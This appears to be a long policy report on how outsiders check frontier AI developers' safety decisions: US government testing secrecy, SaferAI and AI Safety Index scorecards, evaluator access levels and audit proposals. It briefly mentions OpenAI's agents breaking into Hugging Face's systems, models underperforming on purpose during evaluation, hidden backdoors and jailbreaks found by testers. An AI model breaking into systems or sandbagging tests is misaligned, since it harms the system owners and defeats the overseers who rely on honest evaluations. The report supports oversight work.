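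The halt was not complete, as the joint assessment of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, appeared on NIST's website in July. It found that the model's safeguards had not stopped it from attempting offensive cyber operations during the tests. Khanna (2026), a letter to Lutnick from the Democratic congressman Ro Khanna, cites this result but complains that CAISI had reportedly stopped publishing results on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models. The administration had told CAISI in its AI Action Plan to research that subject and publish evaluations "as appropriate".

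The Kimi K3 assessment suggests that the administration was willing to publish some findings about a foreign competitor's model, but it does little to help outsiders check an American developer. The halt probably made less difference to what the public learned about American models than it first seems, because CAISI had rarely published its own findings about them since 2024. But it removed the chance that CAISI would start publishing such findings, as UK AISI did for Claude Mythos Preview in April.

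CAISI also had trouble keeping a director. In April, the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, after four days in the job. Transformer reports that observers attributed this partly to the administration's dislike of Anthropic. Chris Fall took over and resigned in July after three months. Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, then also became CAISI's acting director.

### A framework that companies could not copy

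The administration said on 3 August that it had met the deadline for finishing the framework for testing models. An official confirmed this to CBS News but gave no details of the framework's contents (*Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*, 2026). According to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026), the White House would not say who had seen the document or when companies would start using it.

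The next day, officials briefed invited companies. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) was the first to report, citing three sources, that the White House did not plan to release the framework and would give details only to the companies taking part. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported in September that these companies had seen and commented on a draft, but officials did not let them keep, scan or photograph the final version at the meeting, so they were largely relying on memory.

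Some of the framework's contents leaked. On 4 August, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the framework defined a covered frontier model as a closed-source model with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but did not clearly define "state-of-the-art". It excluded open models, which anyone can download and run. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the tests as measuring offensive cyber capability before wider release.

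Leaving out open models is hard to justify on security grounds, because a developer cannot withdraw or add filters to copies that people have already downloaded. In July, CAISI and UK AISI had found weak safeguards in an open model. The administration may have reconsidered, since The Daily Signal's *SCOOP* (2026) reported on 5 August that it was considering an expansion to open models.

The framework also had no process for companies to report publicly on incidents that a model caused before its release, even if officials had early access to the model. One such incident had occurred in July, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems.

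*White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (CBS News, 2026) reported in September that the White House had still not released the framework. It remained unpublished on 13 October, when Conner asked in *The Many Open Questions* (2026) which models it covered, who had access to it and whether it stopped companies from sharing models with foreign governments. The last question had become urgent for Britain after the White House's request in September.

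In late September, the administration also secured a public promise from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities they signed includes independent audits and internal controls, according to Duball in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. Independent audits could provide some of the information CAISI has not published, depending on what auditors may see and publish. But the administration has not said how it will monitor whether companies keep the promise.

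### Reporting to the White House

On 8 November, the Associated Press reported that officials at CAISI, by then called CAISSI, had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The article, which ABC News carried as *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), cites two former government officials who knew of the discussions and spoke anonymously to protect current staff. It also says that the center still had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. In June, the Journal's sources had described the halt as a pause while the administration carried out the order, but it was still in effect three months after the framework was completed.

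The White House did not answer the Associated Press's specific questions about the center. It said in a statement that Trump had established a Super Intelligence Force ("Super Intelligence" is his preferred term for AI) and had asked his science and technology advisers for a report on risks. It also promised "continued U.S. leadership" in the field. It neither confirmed nor denied the new arrangement, which two anonymous sources had described.

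Critics worried the White House could change or suppress findings to suit the technology industry. Others thought being closer to the president could bring the center more attention and money. The center might well need more money, since it receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget.

A tester close to the White House could also be too harsh on a company. The administration had removed a CAISI director who came from Anthropic, and had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company refused to let the Pentagon use its technology for "any lawful purpose". If officials announced that a Claude model was more dangerous than Anthropic claimed, readers could reasonably wonder whether the dispute had influenced them. Publishing the test results would help to settle that doubt, which could benefit the government as well as the company.

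Cairncross, one of the officials who had reportedly ordered the halt, lost his post as National Cyber Director later in November. DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *Pentagon CIO replaces White House cyber director Sean Cairncross in major shakeup* that Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, replaced him.

### What secrecy protects, and what it costs

Some of this testing has to be secret. The NSA knows about weaknesses in real systems that private evaluators have never seen. If the NSA tests whether a model can find an unpatched flaw in military software, publishing the test would tell attackers where to look. Publication could also spoil the benchmark. For similar reasons, the US nuclear weapons agency had given Anthropic only high-level results from its tests of Claude Opus 4.

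Confidentiality can also improve the testing, because companies are more willing to hand over an unreleased model if officials promise to protect their trade secrets. The order provides for such protection. A government tester can then warn a company privately, and the company can fix its safeguards before release, which benefits the public even if the warning is never disclosed.

But a secret result cannot support or correct a public claim. Suppose a developer announces that its new model is below its threshold for cyberattacks. If the NSA agrees, readers have no more reason to believe the developer. If the NSA disagrees and the developer releases the model anyway, readers do not learn about the dispute. The developer could also mention that the government had tested the model, and many people would take this as approval.

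The administration's defenders have justified the secrecy by citing national security and the fact that the framework is still changing, according to the Daily Signal. The White House did not reply when Semafor asked for its reasons. National security is a strong reason to withhold the test questions and details of what a model can attack, but a weak one for withholding the rules of the process. Neil Chilson, head of AI policy at the Abundance Institute, told the Daily Signal that there might be good reasons to classify the benchmark but "no good reason to hide how the program works". That the framework is still changing is an even weaker reason, because developers regularly revise their own safety frameworks in public.

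Critics from across the political spectrum agreed that the rules should be public but wanted different things from them. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a nonprofit that wants enforceable federal rules, said the rulebook "doesn't work" if only technology companies know what is in it (Nolan, 2026). Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, who worries about overregulation, called the arrangement a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime". Representative Lori Trahan co-sponsors the bipartisan FRONTIER Act, which would move oversight to a civilian agency.

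Secrecy could also make the testing less complete. People in the industry told Semafor that companies may not volunteer if officials did not brief them, because they don't know what they would be agreeing to. Stan (2026) points out in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that officials largely left open-source developers out of the preview. Smaller companies have to guess at tests that large companies have heard described and can prepare for.

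The government could publish considerably more without helping attackers. It could name the models it tested, give the test dates, and say whether it used versions without safeguards and whether it agreed with the developer's determination. UK AISI published scores for Claude Mythos Preview without revealing how to break into a network. Saying only that a model is dangerous would also usually reveal little to attackers, since OpenAI itself announced that Astra had reached its Critical threshold.

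### Outside assessors and published criteria

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), by Mingyan Liu, proposes a way to check the classified process without making the benchmark public. Liu mainly objects that the NSA director both sets the standard for a covered frontier model and decides whether a model meets it. If the standard is badly designed, nobody outside has both the expertise and the access to notice.

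Liu wants the Department of Defense to appoint some of its federally funded research and development centers as assessors. These research organizations, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, work for the government under long-term contracts. They already have secure facilities and experience in AI and cybersecurity. Their contracts restrict outside work, so they do not depend on money from the companies whose models they would assess. This would avoid SecureBio's problem of selling tests to some of the developers it evaluates.

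Federal agencies would still make the final decision, much as they do in the government's programme for approving cloud services. An assessor might find that the benchmark allows each model only one attempt at a task that it usually solves on the fifth try. The NSA could then correct the test before using it to decide that a model is below the threshold.

Liu's other proposal is about trusted partners, the organisations that get a covered model early. The order does not say how to qualify. Liu wants NIST to consult the NSA and CISA, then publish criteria based on what an organisation does. A rural hospital or a small power company could then see whether it was eligible, and outsiders could object if the government favoured a firm that did not meet them. This proposal needs very little secrecy and would be easier to adopt than the other.

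The assessors would be more independent of developers than of the government. The NSA belongs to the Department of Defense, which would choose the assessors and already pays for much of their work, so a center might hesitate to criticise the NSA. Liu thinks the reviews are manageable because the contracts and facilities already exist, but they would take time. If a center spent 10 of the 30 days checking the tests of a new model, the agencies would have only 20 left to act on the results. Checking the benchmark in advance would avoid most of that delay.

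Neither proposal alone would let the public know what the government had concluded about a particular model. The NSA or an assessor would also have to publish whether it agreed with the developer, in an attestation like those the STREAM checklist recommends.

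## Watchdog scorecards: SaferAI and the AI Safety Index

Most people cannot see classified test results or the passages that companies redact from evaluators' reports, so they must judge developers by public documents. Two nonprofits use those documents to grade developers. SaferAI, based in France, scores companies' safety frameworks against a long checklist. The Future of Life Institute publishes the AI Safety Index, in which a panel of experts grades each company's conduct more broadly.

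For both scorecards, graders decide what a responsible company should do, collect evidence of whether each company does it, grade that evidence and combine the grades. The scores describe a company's policies or general conduct, so they are only indirect evidence of whether a particular model had reached a capability threshold. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) similarly notes that the index scores do not certify how safely individual models perform.

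### How SaferAI marks a framework

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025; revised March 2026) assessed 12 companies against 65 criteria that SaferAI had adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. It considered only the companies' frameworks. SaferAI's first ratings, in 2024, had also covered model reports and research papers, but those sources vary greatly in depth and may describe something a company did only once. Leaving them out makes the comparison fairer but excludes the documents in which companies explain their decisions about whether a model has reached a threshold.

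The criteria form four groups, each worth 25% of the total:

- **Risk identification:** which dangers the company considers, whether it looks for unknown ones, and how it thinks a capability could lead to harm.
- **Risk analysis and evaluation:** how much risk the company will accept, which thresholds it sets, and what its safeguards must achieve at each.
- **Risk treatment:** what the safeguards are, and how the company keeps checking both them and the model's capabilities.
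- **Risk governance:** who makes decisions, who can challenge them, and who audits the company.

Each criterion receives a score of 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100%, where 0% means that the framework does not mention the subject and 100% means that the company's approach is exemplary. A firm promise ("we will") scores higher than a loose one ("we may consider"). Two researchers marked the frameworks first, and two more checked the marks for consistency. They published the reasoning behind all 780 marks, with quotations from the frameworks.

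| Company | Identification | Analysis | Treatment | Governance | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 26% | 21% | 41% | 49% | 34% |
| OpenAI | 32% | 28% | 38% | 35% | 33% |
| G42 | 17% | 18% | 24% | 38% | 24% |
| Meta | 23% | 27% | 20% | 15% | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 22% | 21% | 27% | 12% | 20% |
| Microsoft | 7% | 13% | 28% | 25% | 18% |
| Amazon | 11% | 16% | 23% | 21% | 18% |
| xAI | 22% | 21% | 5% | 16% | 16% |
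| NVIDIA | 14% | 11% | 14% | 23% | 16% |
| Magic | 12% | 14% | 8% | 10% | 11% |
| Naver | 7% | 7% | 8% | 18% | 10% |
| Cohere | 7% | 5% | 12% | 7% | 8% |

The median score is 18%. A company that copied the best provision any of the 12 companies had written for each criterion would score 54%, so the low scores are partly due to companies lacking provisions that others have already written. Anthropic's score is for version 2.2 of its policy, which was in force when it released Claude Opus 4.

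### What one criterion adds to the total

One of the 65 criteria is whether independent outsiders review the company's methods for testing capabilities. It counts for 0.75% of the total score (0.15 × 0.40 × 0.50 × 0.25). It carries 15% of the marks for capability monitoring, which carries 40% of the marks for continuous monitoring. Continuous monitoring is half of risk treatment, and risk treatment is a quarter of the total.

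Amazon received 10% on this criterion, which contributed 0.075 of a percentage point to its total of 18%. Full marks would have raised that total by less than 0.7 of a point. Amazon earned the 10% for writing that it used "proprietary test sets built in collaboration with experts". Stelling and colleagues gave little credit for this because the experts might not have been outsiders, and Amazon described no process for third parties to review how it decides whether a model has reached a threshold.

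Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind also received 10%. The highest mark, 25%, went to the AI developer Magic and to G42, a technology company in the United Arab Emirates.

By the same arithmetic, little of the total score concerns threshold determinations. The five criteria on testing capabilities are together worth 5%, and the three on defining risk thresholds just under 5%. A company with perfect marks on all eight and zero on the rest would score about 10%, the same as Naver.

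### How the AI Safety Index works

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) describes its purpose as putting "reputational pressure" on companies to meet higher standards. The latest edition, from July 2026, assesses nine companies on 37 indicators in six domains. Risk assessment, the domain closest to threshold determinations, covers tests for dangerous capabilities, elicitation, uplift trials, independent review of a company's evaluations, outside testing before release, and rewards for people who find flaws.

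Institute staff gather evidence from public documents, news reports and a survey of the companies. Seven reviewers then grade the domains they know about. They include Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, and Robert Trager, who directs the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. Each reviewer decides how much weight to give the indicators within a domain. The institute averages the reviewers' grades for each domain, then averages the six domain grades.

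Risk assessment therefore makes up a sixth of the overall score, so a company could fail at testing for dangerous capabilities and still have one of the best grades in the index. If the reviewers had given Anthropic an F for risk assessment instead of a C+, its overall score would have fallen by about 0.4, leaving it roughly level with OpenAI in second place.

### What changed between editions

The summer edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) credited only one of seven companies, Anthropic, with reporting an uplift trial. It did not account for Grok 4 because the reviewers finished scoring in early July.

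The winter edition, also titled *AI Safety Index* (2025), followed in December. This is how its grades compare with those of summer 2026.

| Company | Overall, winter 2025 | Overall, summer 2026 | Risk assessment | Safety frameworks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.67 (C+) | 2.66 (C+) | B to C+ | C+ to B- |
| OpenAI | 2.31 (C+) | 2.28 (C) | B to C+ | C+ to C+ |
| Google DeepMind | 2.08 (C) | 2.01 (C) | C+ to C+ | C+ to C |
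| Meta | 1.10 (D) | 1.32 (D+) | D to D+ | D+ to C- |
| Z.ai | 1.12 (D) | 0.88 (D-) | D+ to F | D- to D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.98 (D-) | 0.87 (D-) | D to F | F to D- |
| xAI | 1.17 (D) | 0.65 (F) | D to D- | D+ to D |
| DeepSeek | 1.02 (D) | 0.47 (F) | D to F | F to F |
| Mistral | not graded | 0.33 (F) | F | F |

OpenAI's overall grade fell from C+ to C because its score dropped by 0.03 and crossed the grade boundary at 2.3. That drop is too small to be meaningful, especially since the panel had a new member and the index had two new indicators. Grades for risk assessment fell further, with Anthropic and OpenAI both going from B to C+, although reviewers still praised Anthropic's tests of autonomy and OpenAI's wide range of evaluations.

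In 2026, the reviewers complained mainly about a lack of evidence that outsiders need. No company had run an uplift trial on the flagship model the panel considered, and almost none had obtained a genuinely independent review of its evaluations. Google DeepMind and OpenAI offered to pay outside testers, which the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) treats as a limit on those testers' independence.

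OpenAI was the only company to disclose how outside testing related to its internal use of a model. It said that the testing "was only completed after some period of broad internal use". A dangerous capability that only the outside testers would have noticed could therefore have caused harm inside the company before the testing was finished.

The panel considered evidence only up to 3 June 2026, so the grades do not reflect the break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI's finding that Astra was Critical in cybersecurity, or Anthropic's declaration about automated AI research.

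### Google DeepMind under both methods

SaferAI gave Google DeepMind's framework 20%, one percentage point below Meta's. In the winter 2025 index, the panel gave Google a C+ for its framework and Meta a D+. By the next summer, Google was still ahead, with a C to Meta's C-, even though the institute had by then based this part of its evidence partly on SaferAI's.

Stelling and colleagues attribute the difference to their focus on explicit commitments. Meta promised more clearly to model threats and to monitor its models after release, while Google used phrases such as "may be updated if deemed necessary". Google also scored only 12% on governance, partly because it referred to "appropriate corporate governance bodies" without naming them.

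The index reviewers also criticised Google for unclear decision-making authority, but they could give more weight to its strengths, such as matching security levels to capability levels. They considered Meta's treatment of chemical and biological risks inadequate. The two groups of raters disagreed more about which facts mattered most than about the facts themselves.

Both scorecards ranked Anthropic first and OpenAI second, but the scores give very different impressions. Anthropic's 34% from SaferAI looks like a clear failure, while its C+ for frameworks in the winter index looks mediocre. The scores differ because the standards do. SaferAI's full marks represent an aspirational standard drawn from industries that have managed serious risks for decades, while the index reviewers apply their own judgement to a letter scale.

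SaferAI's scale has changed. *Towards quantitative AI risk management* describes an earlier system in which SaferAI scored companies out of five. All of them fell far short of the "strong" level, which began above four. None of these numbers measures how likely a company is to be right about whether a model has reached a threshold.

The scorecards' agreement about the leaders is also weaker evidence than two independent judgements would be, because both rely heavily on what companies publish about themselves. If a company described its practices too favourably, both sets of raters would probably score it too high.

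### Strong frameworks and weak determinations

The version of Anthropic's policy that earned SaferAI's highest total, including 75% for its approach to elicitation, also governed the Claude 4 determinations. In the uplift trial for those models, Anthropic set a danger threshold that would have required a score of 125%. It also cleared Claude Sonnet 4 despite two virology results above the threshold for ruling out danger. These problems could not affect SaferAI's score because SaferAI scored the policy, and the test thresholds and results were in the model report. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that, under their method, a company can similarly earn marks for having thresholds even if it sets them too high to catch dangerous models.

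OpenAI scored 50%, the highest of any company, for defining what its safeguards against misaligned models must achieve. The Midas Project later accused OpenAI of leaving out these safeguards when it released GPT-5.3-Codex.

A weak framework does not prove that a determination was careless. Google's framework scored poorly for vague commitments, but Google still treated Gemini 2.5 Deep Think as possibly over the framework's biology threshold and added safeguards.

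Scorecards are more useful when a company has no clear rule to apply. xAI's draft framework contained specific capability thresholds, which the company removed from the final version in August 2025. Stelling and colleagues point out that Grok 4 scored above the draft's thresholds on cyber tests. This helps explain why xAI's report on Grok 4, published the same month, did not state whether the model had reached a threshold. By 2026 the index panel considered xAI's thresholds "effectively non-binding", because xAI had no procedure linking a crossed threshold to a release decision.

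### Objections to scorecards

One objection to scorecards is that they reward companies for publishing documents rather than for being safe. A company that tests carefully but writes little gets a low score, while one that makes ambitious promises can score well without keeping them. Stelling and colleagues accept both points, but reply that companies should publish these commitments so that others can hold them to account, and that a framework with a low score, taken at face value, still probably describes inadequate risk management.

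This is a good reply for frameworks, particularly now that California can penalise companies for breaking their own. The law gives companies a reason to make vague promises, which SaferAI's scoring counters by rewarding precise ones. But precise promises may also be easier to make for a company that is unlikely to have to act on them soon. G42, which does not develop leading models, came third overall and had the best mark for external audits. SaferAI disclosed that it had helped write G42's framework.

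The objection applies more strongly to parts of the index. Two of its ten information-sharing indicators are whether a company answered the institute's own survey and whether it endorsed a statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence. A company could do neither and still test its models well.

Scores also depend on how the raters weight each criterion. All 12 companies scored 0% on SaferAI's criterion for promising to let outside evaluators write their reports without interference. The history of METR's redacted reports suggests that such a promise would be valuable, but it would add at most 0.19 of a point to a company's total. A "strong tone from the top", meaning language that shows a commitment to managing risk, can add up to 0.83 of a point, more than four times as much.

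Anthropic leads OpenAI by one point because it scored high on governance, which counts for 25% of the total. If governance counted for less than about 19%, and the other three groups shared the rest equally, OpenAI would lead.

SaferAI publishes its weights and marks, so anyone who disagrees can recalculate the totals. Readers can't recalculate the index's grades, because reviewers choose their own weights and the institute keeps their individual grades confidential. It wants experts to emphasise what they consider most important, which is sensible when the evidence is hard to compare, but readers can't check whether a reviewer's other commitments affected a grade. One panel member, Sneha Revanur, is president of Encode, whose general counsel had publicly questioned OpenAI's defence in the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute. The institute says it chose reviewers without conflicts of interest, but it does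 not disclose who graded OpenAI's framework.

Raters cannot see most of a company's internal work, and this is the hardest objection to answer. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it has to assume official reports are truthful. Companies rarely disclose enough about how well they protect their model weights, so the institute does not try to grade it. Its survey fills some gaps, as OpenAI's answer about internal use shows, but only an auditor with access to the company could verify the answers.

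Raters can also misjudge work that is public. One reviewer wrote in 2026 that Anthropic had "no independent audit and minimal external footprint". This seems harsh, since METR had already published three reviews of Anthropic's risk arguments, one of which found serious faults in the company's staff survey. The reviewer may have meant that nobody had audited the evaluations of Anthropic's flagship model as a whole, which would be a fairer criticism.

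### How companies have responded

Companies' most visible response is whether they answer the survey. Five leading companies answered it for the winter 2025 edition (Cumming, 2025, *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments*). Five of the nine companies did so for the next edition: Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Z.ai. xAI did not, for the first time since the first edition.

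There is much less evidence that grades change what companies do. In summer 2025, the Future of Life Institute advised Anthropic to publish its full whistleblowing policy, as OpenAI had done. A year later, the institute listed both companies as having published one. Anthropic may have acted on the advice or had other reasons. No company appears to have said publicly that it changed a practice because of a grade.

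Some companies made changes that lowered their scores. xAI and Google DeepMind both revised their frameworks while SaferAI was assessing them. xAI dropped a commitment to have outsiders test its safeguards and wrote instead that it "may" give outside testers unredacted versions of its publications. Google's framework had specified a doubling of the pace of AI research progress, but the revision referred only to "substantially accelerating" it. Stelling and colleagues found no clear justification for these changes. They note that Anthropic, by contrast, explained at length its February 2026 decision to drop its promise to pause unilaterally.

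Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported that by July, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or abandoned earlier commitments to pause development. One index reviewer wrote that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". But the panel raised the grade for Anthropic's framework from C+ to B- because it still considered that framework the most detailed of the nine companies'.

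## What the cases have in common and where they differ

Outsiders checked these decisions at different times and with very different evidence. In the table below, "nothing on record" means only that no public source reports a change.

| Case | Who checked | What they checked | Before release? | What they could see | Who published | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, May 2025 | Deloitte, SecureBio, UK and US institutes | Capability, safeguards | Yes | Helpful-only models, unpublished results | Anthropic | Stronger classifiers, same determinations |
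| ChatGPT agent, July 2025 | SecureBio, UK AISI, FAR.AI and others | Capability, safeguards | Yes | Helpful-only model, monitors' reasoning | OpenAI | Seven attacks patched |
| Grok 4, July 2025 | Unnamed third party | Hacking capability | Not stated | Not stated | xAI, six weeks late | Nothing on record |
| Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, August 2025 | Seven unnamed experts, several unnamed groups | Capability | Yes | Not stated | Google | Experts' estimates fed into the determination |
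| Model reports of spring 2025 | Stein-Perlman, Reed and colleagues | Published evidence | No | Public documents | The auditors | Nothing on record |
| Opus 4 sabotage report, October 2025 | METR | Safety argument | No | Unredacted report, internal evidence | METR | Anthropic corrected an error |
| GPT-5.3-Codex, February 2026 | Midas Project | Compliance | No | Public documents | Midas Project | OpenAI promised clearer wording |
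| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | UK AISI | Hacking capability | No general release | The model | UK AISI | Nothing on record |
| Opus 4.6 and AI research, May 2026 | METR | Evidence for the determination | No | Non-public material | METR | Correction expected to a claim about staff |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, June 2026 | SecureBio | Capability, safeguards | Partly | Helpful-only model, filters off | SecureBio | Nothing on record |
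| GPT-5.6 Sol, June 2026 | US government | Not disclosed | Reportedly | Not disclosed | Nobody | OpenAI limited the first release |
| Pace of AI research at Anthropic, autumn 2026 | METR | Capability | Not tied to a release | Internal records, interviews | METR, heavily redacted | Anthropic declared the threshold met, on other grounds |

### More effect on safeguards than on determinations

No developer in the table is known to have reversed a threshold determination because an outsider disagreed with it, but several changed their safeguards after outsiders broke them.

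Companies can act on a jailbreak more easily than on a test score. Once a tester shows them a method that gets dangerous answers out of a model, they can repeat the attack, block it and ask the tester to try again. But when a model beats most virologists on an exam, a company can accept the score and still dispute how much the model would help a novice in a laboratory.

Outsiders also had little to overturn when a determination was precautionary. Once Anthropic had decided to treat Opus 4 as over the threshold, a worrying result from Deloitte could only support that decision. Outsiders could have changed more by challenging a negative determination, such as the one for o3 or Claude Sonnet 4, but the critics who did so had only the published reports to work from and wrote after the models were released.

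Outsiders came closest to shaping a determination in the case of Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, where external experts took part in the exercise that Google mainly relied on. Anthropic declared its threshold for automated AI research met five days after METR published its assessment, but gave its expectations of future models as the reason.

The pattern may partly reflect what companies choose to publicise. A company looks responsible when it describes a flaw it fixed, but it has less reason to announce that testers persuaded it not to assign a lower risk rating. So outsiders may have influenced a determination without the public learning of it.

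Every published compliance check in the table came from someone without inside access. OpenAI describes three broad forms of outside work: independent evaluations of capability and risk, reviews of its methods, and probing by subject experts. None of these checks whether the company followed its own framework. The Frontier Model Forum (2025) says its members use outside assessments "where appropriate" to confirm safety claims or add expertise. In practice, the developer usually chooses the question that outside assessors are asked to answer.

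Developers still do most of the testing. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traced 519 evaluations cited in 75 public model reports and found that 68% were internal, which leaves about 166 with an outside evaluator.

Some evaluators now doubt that release is the right moment for a check. In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026), Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, said "external deployment is just no longer the important barrier for harm". Others want outsiders to test models during training. The break-in at Hugging Face supports their view, because a check just before release would have come too late to prevent it.

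### Three kinds of access

"Access" can mean logging in to a chatbot or working inside the company. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides it into access to the model, information about the model, and time.

With black-box access, evaluators can question a model and read its answers, sometimes along with its written reasoning. Grey-box access lets them see some of its internal workings or train it further on their own data. White-box access lets them see all of its internal calculations. Evaluators may also receive information about the training data, the product's settings, the developer's own test results and the safeguards. Charnock and colleagues combine these kinds of access and information into three levels.

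| Level | Model | Information | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box, including helpful-only versions, written reasoning and the option to switch filters off | Mostly minimal, such as the system prompt and excluded training topics, with more detail on safeguards | At least 20 business days |
| AL2 | Grey-box, including further training, the probabilities behind each answer and the filters' responses | Also detailed test methods and product settings | At least 20 business days |
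| AL3 | White-box | Also full internal test reports and a detailed breakdown of the training data | More than 20 business days |

Deeper access makes evaluators less likely to miss a dangerous ability. Suppose a model gives the correct short answer to a dangerous question 1% of the time. An evaluator who asks 20 times has about an 82% chance of never seeing that answer, but an attacker who asks 300 times will probably get it. With access to the model's answer probabilities, an evaluator can see the 1% directly. White-box access could also help evaluators detect a model that underperforms on purpose, because its internal activity may show signs of this that its answers don't.

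The same access creates risks for the company. Answer probabilities can reveal a model's size and design, and a dishonest evaluator could use a helpful-only version to plan a cyberattack. RUSI, a British defence and security think tank, worked with 39 experts on a matrix of access types and their risks (RUSI, 2026). Charnock and colleagues think companies can manage most of these risks with remote access, temporary accounts and supervised reading rooms, as other industries do. They consider AL2 clearly feasible. As of January 2026, they knew of no outside evaluator who had tried white-box access on a closed model.

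Three of the cases show how unevenly companies have granted access.

According to Charnock and colleagues, the outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4 had one week, a quarter of the time in AL1. Deloitte's staff spent three days on the models. They had helpful-only versions, which fits AL1, and Anthropic gave them its complete assessment, which goes well beyond AL1. But evaluators can make only limited use of extra information in so little time.

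**ChatGPT agent and GPT-5.** UK AISI's work on the safeguards falls between AL1 and AL2. The institute could read the monitors' reasoning and OpenAI's content policy, and by August it could test some protections with others switched off. Charnock and colleagues cite such detail about safeguards as an example of AL2. OpenAI does not report giving the institute answer probabilities or letting it train the model further. The work lasted from May to August but covered several versions, so the institute had less time with each.

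To assess the pace of AI research at Anthropic, METR's staff worked inside the company for more than 50 business days and saw confidential records on computing power, staffing and test scores. Their time and access to information were close to AL3. However, they did not ask to try the unreleased models, so their model access was below AL1.

A single access level would not have described METR's assessment accurately, and model reports would be easier to judge if they stated all three kinds of access separately. One kind of access also cannot fully replace another. Charnock and colleagues note that an evaluator with the entire training set may still miss a hidden backdoor that white-box methods would reveal.

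### What the EU code asks for

The levels are partly an attempt to interpret the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. Companies that sign the code must give external evaluators "appropriate" access, information and time, but the code does not define "appropriate" in detail. It refers to "best practice", "the state of the art" and "more innovative" processes, which Charnock and colleagues match to AL1, AL2 and AL3.

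The code is most concrete about time. It has been read to mean that at least 20 business days is appropriate for most kinds of risk and most methods of testing. Anthropic's one-week window for Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, was far shorter. During a longer window, though, a developer may change the model, so that evaluators test a different version from the one it releases.

Charnock and colleagues also find the following terms in the code:

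- For monitoring after release, outside evaluators should get the versions of a model with the fewest safeguards, along with its written reasoning. Charnock and colleagues infer that evaluators need the same before release.
- Evaluation teams should get the system prompt, training data, test sets and earlier results, where these suit the risk and the method.
- Evaluators should test whether safeguards hold up against someone trying to defeat them.

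If regulators accept this reading, AL1 is the least that a signatory can offer, and several of the 2025 cases fell short of it. But the code leaves room for a company to argue that a week is appropriate for a small update, or that its training data has no bearing on a particular test. Charnock and colleagues also relied on public information, so companies may have given some evaluators more access than was publicly disclosed.

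### Auditing a company's claims

A capability test shows what a model did under certain conditions, but not whether a company described its own tests correctly or followed its own rules. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that independent auditors use non-public evidence to verify a company's claims about both, and that they examine the company as a whole. Miles Brundage, formerly head of policy research at OpenAI, launched the auditing organisation AVERI in January 2026, the month the proposal appeared.

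The proposal has its own scale, the AI Assurance Levels, which describe how much confidence a reader can place in an audit:

- **AAL-1** takes weeks to a few months and concentrates on one system. Auditors test several versions of it and see a limited amount of internal material.
- **AAL-2** takes months and includes grey-box access, internal safety documents, records of decisions and interviews with staff from several departments.
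- **AAL-3** is oversight lasting years, with white-box access and the authority to look into anything of concern.
- **AAL-4** is continuous checking designed to catch a company that is actively trying to deceive its auditors.

Brundage and colleagues count METR's review of the Opus 4 sabotage report among the first AAL-1 audits. They recommend AAL-1 for all frontier AI and want the most advanced companies to reach AAL-2 soon. The two levels above AAL-2 are not yet feasible.

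An AAL-2 audit would have helped with several of the disputes about determinations. In the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, auditors could have read the records of OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group and found out how many employees were using the model. AAL-2 auditors would also develop statistical signatures to confirm that the model they tested matches the one on sale. SecureBio had to rely on OpenAI's assurance of this for GPT-5.6 Sol. Auditors would also rerun a sample of the company's own tests, which might have explained why Anthropic and METR got such different scores for Claude Sonnet 3.6.

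Auditing the whole company is meant to prevent a true finding about one system from misleading people about the rest. An auditor might correctly conclude that a public chatbot is well protected, while the company's own researchers work daily with a more capable, less restricted model. A finding can also go out of date when the company changes a filter or adds a tool, so Brundage and colleagues want audits to state the conditions under which their conclusions hold.

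Illinois's SB 315, signed on 6 July, will require frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to commission independent compliance audits and publish summaries starting in January 2028, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). Such an audit could settle a complaint like the Midas Project's. AVERI, which endorsed the bill, has also run a pilot in which Google could not see the evaluator's test prompts, according to three Google DeepMind researchers. Hiding the prompts keeps a company from preparing for them.

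A published summary is useful only if the company cannot hide adverse findings. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) warns that exit clauses may encourage companies to take part but let them keep such findings from the public. Readers then learn only that a review took place. Redactions can also be hard to see, as in the Frontier Risk Report, where METR did not mark every place it left out supporting context.

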